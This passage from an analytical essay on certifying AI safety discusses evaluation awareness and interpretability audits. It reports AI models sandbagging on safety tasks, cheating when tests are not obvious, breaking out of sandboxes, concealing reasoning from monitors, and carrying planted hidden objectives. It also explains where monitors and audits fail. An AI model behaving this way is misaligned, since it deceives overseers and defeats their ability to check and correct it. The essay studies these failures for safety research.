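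The third inference is from what a model writes about a decision to what caused the decision. Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they act or answer, and it reads like a record of their thinking. OpenAI tests whether it is one by changing something in a task, such as adding a hint, and checking whether a second model can tell from the written reasoning that the change affected the answer. In one set of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning contained "an independent-looking rationale". People do this too, for example when they choose a house for its view but justify the choice by the commute. Written reasoning is much better evidence when the task is too hard to do without it, because the text then has to contain at least some of the reasoning that produced the answer. Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier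 models could, so fewer tasks now meet this condition.

Finally, models sound like people. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the Google model's reasoning about a forbidden shortcut: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This reads like fear of disgrace. We can infer such motives in other people partly because they are built and brought up much as we are. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing, so it could produce this sentence without having the fear. Even if it did, the fear would be poor grounds for a certificate, since someone who behaves well to avoid exposure may behave differently when exposure is unlikely.

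Human comparisons can mislead pessimists as well. OpenAI found that Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements in coding tasks presented as safety research, against 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities work. The model's written reasoning usually showed no obvious decision to do worse. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi treats this as extremely alarming, but also quotes Marcus Williams, who suggests that the model finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Both readings compare Astra to a person, either a saboteur or a reluctant employee. Williams says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits the reluctant employee a little better, but to support a motive inferred from a human analogy, we need it to predict new behaviour that rival explanations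 don't.

### How often models recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues did an early study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI researchers cite its observation that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. Developers now report the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than its predecessors, and that it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations.

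Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested either by searching its written reasoning for remarks about the test or by examining its internals. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the internals. An investigator with tools for reading them reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the results, which appear below with the main figures for OpenAI's models.

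| Model | What researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audits in which awareness seemed to shape a choice | 43% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 32% | cheema |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Apollo's tests in which the reasoning mentioned being evaluated | 50.6% | OpenAI |
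| GPT-6 Astra, next setting down | Same | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, same setting as the row above | Same | 27.7% | OpenAI |

The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because the tests differ and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Within each company, the newer models show more awareness of being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI has since reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

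Apollo had three days to test Astra. It concluded that because the model was so aware of being tested and the time was so short, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly says its own model's extra suspicion of being tested makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in real use.

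The same article reports that Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. To estimate how much of this improvement growing awareness of being tested could explain, suppose that such awareness always prevents misbehaviour and that it rose in these tests as it did in the audits, from 35% to 43%. The share of tests without awareness would have fallen from 65% to 57%, which would have reduced the 21% to about 18%. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause, unless Mythos 5.2 is far better at recognising this kind of test.

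There is some evidence that a model can behave better when it is obviously being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, on a task that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On a separate programming task with real flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway. The work took a couple of days and used a single trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the results are what one would expect if a model had become more honest mainly where honesty was obviously being tested.

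### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Researchers can also look for patterns in a model's activations that appear when it recognises that it is being tested, weaken those patterns, and run the tests again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test.

In one 2025 experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic researchers weakened a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

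The effects in later models look smaller. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly going along with misuse or with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or checking whether it is being tested may help it spot suspicious requests, in which case suppression removes a safeguard that also works outside tests. thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, the summary *Evaluation Awareness* again lists increased cooperation with misuse, but little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally.

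These experiments are the most direct evidence on the question, and they are mildly reassuring about the models tested. But in Opus 4.6, suppression reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced awareness the model didn't write down. A small change in behaviour might therefore mean that awareness matters little, or that the researchers removed little of it. Taking reassurance from the results also assumes that the researchers found the right patterns, which depends on the tools for inspecting models. And cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour, without which the 43% figure is hard to use.

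### When models do worse under test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in a safety test than at similar moments in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the test, called Respecting Warnings, an agent meets a restriction partway through a job and should respect it. The result is the opposite of the worry discussed so far, that models behave better when they know somebody is testing them.

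Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task, presumably because it then treated the warning as the trick.

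Those two rates could differ for other reasons, since the cases that a model misreads may also be harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore told the models what to believe. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised its score substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour. The comparison with real use is less firm, because the researchers could only roughly match test cases with real ones.

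Tests can overstate how safe a model is. A model that tries to do what it thinks the examiner wants will do well on any test whose purpose is obvious. OpenAI's system card reports that on the same Respecting Warnings test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra may respect restrictions more, or it may be better at working out what the test is for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use. So the score seems somewhat useful for ranking models, but a certificate needs more than a ranking.

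### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to make tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI does this by taking past conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model continue them from the same point. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents this as an answer to three weaknesses of ordinary tests: they cover too little, they don't represent real use, and models recognise them.

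OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. Another language model simulated the replies of the software tools that Astra tried to use. To check the realism, OpenAI gave a judge model pairs of runs, one original and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. Still, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Odd replies from the simulated tools can reveal the simulation, and OpenAI expects models to get better at noticing them.

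OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced awareness of being tested doesn't explain the difference. But Astra's misbehaviour may have been harder to detect. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor's detection rate for serious misbehaviour was less than 47% as high for Astra as for Sol, Astra would have seriously misbehaved more often than Sol. A gap in detection that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would account for part of the improvement.

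Neither model received a flag at the highest severity. By the rule of three, that puts Astra's rate of such flags below about 1 in 18,000 for tasks like these. The rate of misbehaviour itself could be higher, since the monitor could have missed some.

The method also favours the developer over outside reviewers. OpenAI acknowledges that people outside the laboratories generally can't get evidence from real use, because users' conversations are private. A certifier who can't see the conversations has to take the company's word that they are typical.

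### Comparing tests with deployment

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison suggests another remedy, checking test results against what the model does after release. If the coding agent respected boundaries in 99% of tests but only 90% of real sessions, the company would know not to rely on its tests. But the company can't make that comparison until the agent has worked on real computers. It could begin with its own staff or a few customers and withhold the full certificate until it had those results. After incidents led OpenAI to pause early internal use of another model, it built new tests from the failures and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in production.

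Evidence from real use has gaps too. OpenAI notes that monitors miss some misbehaviour, that rare failures take a long time to appear, and that a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done without it. A model may also learn that its work is monitored in deployment. NPR quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who fears "losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. If an agent behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, its record in closely monitored use won't reveal that either.

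Mallen is less pessimistic about current models. He told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that when they game a task, they aren't pursuing a very long-term goal beyond it. This counts against the most worrying version of the agent in the table, which hides a lasting aim from testers, though it is a narrower claim than saying the models are safe.

### Reading the written reasoning

Written reasoning can expose a bad aim that actions alone don't. If the coding agent writes that it will behave until the test is over, the company learns more from that than from another thousand clean sessions. Clean reasoning is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often a misaligned agent's reasoning would give it away. If that would happen in 80% of reviews, and a safe agent's reasoning always looked clean, a safe agent would be 5 times as likely as a misaligned one to produce a clean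 review. If it would happen in only 20%, the safe agent would be 1.25 times as likely to do so.

OpenAI has reported that this kind of evidence is getting worse. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. The system card attributes most of the drop in what Astra's reasoning reveals to the reasoning being shorter and less informative. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at greater length.

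Astra can also change the form of its reasoning when told to. OpenAI gave models problems and told them how to write their reasoning, such as only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Readers can put less trust in reasoning that a model can adjust at will, even though writing in lowercase is itself harmless.

OpenAI noted that the most worrying results came mainly from tests in which researchers had told the model to avoid detection. It found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, and in its other tests Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol. But some of the evidence for that last point comes from monitors that read the reasoning, so it can't fully offset the loss of monitorability. OpenAI also promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit"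 without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it gave no figure, so it is hard to say what would break the promise. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra has since proved harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-6 Astra.

Even a perfect reader of a model's transcripts would miss reasoning that the model never wrote down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to Anthropic's assessment of that model, and adds that the models judging the transcripts came largely from the same family as the model under test. If they share its assumptions, their agreement adds little evidence. The post concludes that some of the assessment's verdicts were too confident, but does not claim that the model was unsafe.

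### Claims that the model is unable to do harm

The remaining remedy is an inability claim, like the one DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers still depend on such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argues that the model cannot help create novel chemical or biological weapons, because it still has several weaknesses that had ruled out this ability in an earlier model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than its predecessors in several tests but still did badly in absolute terms on new tests of covert action. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, the company takes those low scores as support for relying on its own ability to detect harmful actions when the stakes are high.

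A model that suspects it is being tested may also score low on purpose, as DeepMind acknowledged about its own tests. When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected. That doesn't mean Astra does this unprompted, or that Mythos 5.2 did, but a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model often suspects a test. Evidence from outside the test helps. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 can't replace the company's researchers rests partly on its overall pace of development, which is harder for a model to fake than a test score. In September, Anthropic said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of that pace due to AI.

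Claims that a system is incapable of harm also become outdated as models improve. Denar.mk reports that by November the evaluation group METR had estimated, with many uncertainties, that internal models were roughly doubling the speed of Anthropic's AI progress. In cybersecurity, such claims already fail for the strongest models, such as Astra, which OpenAI judges to have reached its critical threshold. If the coding company built its agent on such a model, it couldn't claim that the agent was unable to break into computers. It would have to show that the agent wouldn't try, or that the company's barriers would stop the agent if it did.

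## Checking interpretability tools on models with known flaws

An agent that behaves well only under test must differ internally from one that always behaves well, or the two would behave the same way everywhere. Interpretability researchers try to find such differences by working out what a model computes from its activations and the weights it learned in training. If the coding company could recognise an aim of breaking into computers this way, it could refuse the certificate before the agent ever acted on that aim.

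Suppose the company's interpretability team examines the agent for a month and finds nothing. As with the behavioural tests, the certifier needs to know whether the team's tools would have detected a flaw if there had been one. Studying the agent longer won't settle that, because nobody knows whether the agent is safe.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Researchers get around this with planted flaws, like the one in the versions of the agent that the company trained to attempt break-ins. One team plants the flaw, and a second team searches for it without knowing what it is. The first team also hands over some clean models, so that the searchers can't do well by reporting a flaw every time. The detection rate, d, is the share of flawed models the searchers catch, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of clean models they wrongly flag. The likelihood ratio of "nothing found"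 is then

(1 − f) ÷ (1 − d).

If a tool catches half of the flawed models and wrongly flags a tenth of the clean ones, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. The coding company's tests had left a 5.9% chance that its agent breaks into computers only outside tests, and a clean result from this tool would lower that to 3.4%. A tool that caught 99% of flawed models would lower it to 0.1%, even if it wrongly flagged 40% of clean ones. Reducing false alarms helps much less. Eliminating them would raise the first tool's ratio only from 1.8 to 2, because the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − d), where d is the share of flawed models the tool catches.

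A probe is a simple formula, often just a weighted sum of activations, that researchers fit to labelled examples of, say, honest and deceptive behaviour. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents. Given one falsified and one honest example at random, the probe would rank them correctly about 98% of the time. But with its threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification. With false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9%. Taken at face value, those rates give a clean reading a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favour of no falsification at the first threshold and 1.2 at the second.

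Even these ratios are probably too high, since the false-alarm rate is per turn and the detection rate is per run. If a run has 20 turns, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of clean runs will set off the probe, and the first ratio drops to about 1.5. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed the work of Google's Gemini, so it was detecting signs of falsification in a transcript. It may do better or worse on the activations of the model that did the falsifying.

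### Two auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found the objective.

That is encouraging, since a team is unlikely to name the right objective by luck. But all four teams examined the same model, so the game measured only how easy one flaw was to find. Even if the true detection rate were 75%, finding nothing would have a likelihood ratio of at most 4. With only four teams, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 20%.

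The game also lacked clean models designed to provoke false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added them. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by scoring low on purpose. A team mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a particular trigger, and the other three were clean but could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages halfway through a problem. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart, then had another 80 hours when it could also retrain the models.

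| | First phase | Second phase, with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models flagged | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Clean models flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The only model the searchers cleared in the first phase was Cedar, which was sandbagging. They wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". If Taylor and colleagues had scored detection alone, the searchers would have had a respectable 50%. But the searchers cleared none of the clean models, which shows that they were reacting to oddity rather than to sandbagging.

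Five models and one team are too few to estimate error rates, as Taylor and colleagues say. Their model-makers were also trying to fool the searchers, which an ordinary developer wouldn't do. Probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to harmless habits, and the searchers didn't trust them enough to rely on them. An interpretability team that measured error rates beforehand would at least know how much weight to give the probes' results.

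Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models showed their full ability on that test. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But a developer claiming that a model lacks an ability can train it on a few correct answers and then measure what it can do, without knowing whether it was sandbagging before. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, though they warn that sandbagging may have been easier to remove from their models than from one that learned it without being deliberately trained to.

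### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and a team can't be tested again on a model whose flaw it already knows. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead and built 56 flawed models for it to examine. They chose 14 flaws, including secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations, and trained each into models using either conversations that displayed the flaw or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

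| Tools available to the agent | Runs that identified the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words were supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

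In each of the three best methods, a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts and the agent read the results, without looking inside the model being tested. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed activations helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their flaw from documents and had weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The honesty adjustment did worst, partly because it often led models to confess to flaws they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

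Sometimes a tool found the right clue but the agent didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue, so these figures may understate what the tools can do.

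AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but less useful for judging how much evidence a clean result provides. All 56 models have a planted flaw, so there is no false-alarm rate. The agent must also submit ten guesses, nine of which can be wrong without penalty, and it can't report that it found nothing. Even with the most successful tool, a clean result would be at most 2.4 times as likely from a model without a flaw as from a model with one. On the hardest models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, that limit falls to about 1.3.

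### Explanations that survive scrambling the model

An interpretability tool can also fail by giving a convincing explanation that has little to do with what the model learned. This happened with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. If the network labels a picture "bird" and the map highlights the bird, people tend to believe the map.

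Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all together or layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. Everything a network learns is in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change when the weights change. A second check retrains the network on shuffled labels, which should also change the maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such maps may show only the outlines in the picture.

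*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of this check depend on the task. The researchers made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so they knew roughly what the map should highlight. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. Failing the original check may therefore reflect the pictures as much as the method. A fair test needs a task where scrambling the weights should change the explanation.

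The same problem has since come up with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A language model then reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". Researchers score the description by checking whether a language model can use it to pick out the text where the feature was active. High scores seem to show that the autoencoder has found concepts the model uses.

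Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this analysis on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on scrambled versions of them. In one version they redrew every weight at random, keeping only the average and spread of each block of weights. In another they redrew every weight except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. A scrambled network can't predict text, so any concepts it had learned should be gone and the scores should fall. In many settings the scores stayed close to the trained network's, especially for the larger models.

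The scores did drop almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained network random noise in place of each word. The most likely explanation for the scrambled networks' high scores is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature that is active on a single word is very easy to describe. One measurement did separate the trained network from the scrambled ones. In the trained network, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the scrambled networks they stayed tied to one word or a few.

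Sparse autoencoders may still be useful, and Heap and colleagues accept that some of the autoencoders' features reflect learned computation. But if the coding company reported that 90% of its agent's features had accurate descriptions, the certifier should ask what the figure was for a scrambled copy of the agent.

### Descriptions in plain English

Newer tools describe a model's activations in sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, one copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards a close match. Anthropic reports in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the tool helped diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and that investigators using it were better at finding a planted flaw than those using the alternatives. Noqta,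 a secondary source, puts the success rate at 12–15% with the tool and less than 3% without it. If that is right, the tool is an improvement, but finding nothing with it is at most about 1.2 times as likely when the flaw is absent as when it is present.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. It shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, much as a shelf mark picks out a library book without describing what is in it. An experiment in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* bears this out. The researchers started one autoencoder's training from entirely implausible statements. It went on to reconstruct activations almost as well as the ordinary kind, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. (The same study found that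 the method has some resistance to milder problems, such as irrelevant statements in its starting material.)

Tests of interpretability tools on cases with known answers give mixed results. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true accounts of conversations with false ones and found that the tool's descriptions favoured the true account in all 320 comparisons. But anyone could have settled those questions by reading the conversation, and the paper didn't test claims about the model's own processing. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the planted flaw was a secret word. Descriptions of one family of test models mentioned the right word 35.8% of the time. They usually mentioned any given wrong word less than 2% of the time, but "snow" appeared in up to 12.6% of the descriptions for some models that had a different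 word. Reading many descriptions of the same model helps an auditor identify most words, but it helps much less with "flag" and "flame", which the descriptions rarely mentioned. Training the tool for longer isn't a reliable fix, since *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that extended training could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

A stronger check is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld give the example of asking Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that seemed to stand for Texas, replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misread the feature, the answer probably wouldn't have changed in that way. This took a lot of human work for a single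 question, but a certifier could still require it for the few descriptions on which a safety argument depends.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these detection rates come from deliberately planted flaws, which may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues compared the activations of 33 specially trained models with those of the originals. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed the subject of the extra training. They concluded that such traces are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary training, which mixes many subjects and aims, and recommended blending in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a flaw.

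Tests on planted flaws can also underestimate how well a tool works. Taylor and colleagues think a model trained specifically to fool its examiners may be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident. In AuditBench, changing only how the researchers planted the flaws and trained the models to hide them lowered the average success rate from 51.3% to 22.2%. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the flaws were planted, and nobody knows which method produces flaws most like those that arise in ordinary training.

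Researchers can also test their tools on flaws that arose naturally. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, began with five planted flaws, each paired with a clean model that had otherwise similar training. Ten standard attacks, with 100 answers per model, failed to distinguish the flawed models from the clean ones. The researchers then trained each model on blatant examples of the flaw, changing only a small fraction of the adjustable weights. The flawed models learned the behaviour faster than the clean ones, presumably because they already had much of what it required.

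Kane and colleagues then tried the method on an openly available model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered this but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let training change 5% of the adjustable weights, the model made 64% as many false claims as it did after unrestricted training, and showed neither of the other two behaviours. This is some of the best evidence that a method tested on planted flaws can also work on natural ones. But an auditor has to guess the flaw to write the examples, and the difference between the behaviours disappears if training changes too few weights or too many. Kane and colleagues haven't yet tried the method in a realistic audit or compared it with other methods in that setting.

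### When nobody has the answer key

Natural flaws can still serve as tests if people can recognise them. It is much harder to test a tool on questions that people would get wrong. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu stated this problem precisely in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using plans too complicated for people to follow. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show under a given plan. People approve the plans whose forecasts look good. But a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera can produce the same video as one that keeps the diamond safe. To forecast that video, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally. So the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's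 internals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor has computed into human terms, so after the theft it answers no. A "human simulator" computes what a person watching the video would believe, so it answers yes. People judge the training cases correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers on them, and more cases of the same kind won't distinguish them. If people misjudge a case, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

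Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or some other reporter, and they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. One suggested fix was to reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internals, since a human simulator needs only the video and the plan. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter could use the internals as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

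The coding company would face the same difficulty if it trained a probe to detect unauthorised access, using sessions its engineers had labelled. The probe might learn to predict what an engineer would call unauthorised, rather than what is unauthorised. To check, the company could stage break-ins that look innocent to the labellers. If the probe catches those, it isn't merely predicting the labellers' judgement. It could still be predicting the judgement of someone as well informed as the people who staged the break-ins, and it would then fail in sessions that nobody at the company understands. Planted flaws can't rule that out, because whoever plants a flaw has to understand it.

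### How much assurance to expect

People now discover ways to trick a model into misbehaving only by chance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that if people could look inside a model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. Other optimists add that a deceptive AI can easily say the right things, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder.

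Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hold a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post written in a personal capacity, he argues that people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard but forget to apply it to interpretability. Current interpretability tools make errors too, and a single part of a network often represents many things at once. He also doesn't see how anyone could show that a model contains no deceptive machinery, because a search may have missed it. He doubts that either approach will make people highly confident (perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) about a system much cleverer than they are.

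One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another answered that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda accepts that large numbers of AI researchers might one day make breakthroughs he can't foresee. He also thinks interpretability is well worth having as one of several imperfect methods, since it may catch what the others miss. Later that year, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's move from trying to understand models completely to using methods it can test on practical tasks. He told 80,000 Hours that simple probes are among his favourite methods.

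The measured results support Nanda's view about clearing a model. None of the searches described here comes near the 99% detection rate that a certifier would want before treating "nothing found" as strong evidence. The results support the optimists more when a tool does find something. Suppose a probe for hidden break-in aims had the error rates that *AgentDecept* reports for falsification. Taken at face value, those rates mean that no alarm would lower the coding agent's estimated risk only from 5.9% to 2.7%, while an alarm would raise it to 64%. The company should therefore add such an alarm to its refusal list before it runs the probe. Otherwise, the team may explain the alarm away, as it did the three attempted break-ins.

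## What a mathematical proof of safety does and does not cover

Even a perfect record in 10,000 tests would show only that the coding company's barrier, which blocks connections to any computer not on the customer's list, probably lets through fewer than 3 in 10,000. Formal verification could do much better, because it means proving, by the rules of logic, that a program has a stated property on every input it could receive. The core of the barrier might look like this:

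```
for each address the agent asks for:
    if the address is on the customer's list:
        open a connection to it
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

The company wants to prove that this program never opens a connection to an address off the list. That statement is the specification. The internet's newer address format allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses, so a tester trying a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The proof takes a few lines. At the start, the program has opened no connections, so it hasn't broken the rule. Only one line opens a connection, and the program reaches that line only when the address is on the list, so if the rule held before a request, it still holds afterwards. The rule therefore holds after any number of requests.

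For longer programs, people use software to check each step. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of the programming language Dafny. The programmer states the required property and adds hints, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop, and a tool tries to complete the proof.

### Verifiers that refuse when they can't prove

A sound verifier never approves a program that lacks the specified property. If it can't find a proof, it rejects the program, even though the program may have the property. Suppose the company's verifier approves a program only if every line that opens a connection comes directly under a check of the list. It would approve the barrier above, but it would reject a program that first checked a batch of addresses and then opened the connections, even though that program also obeys the rule.

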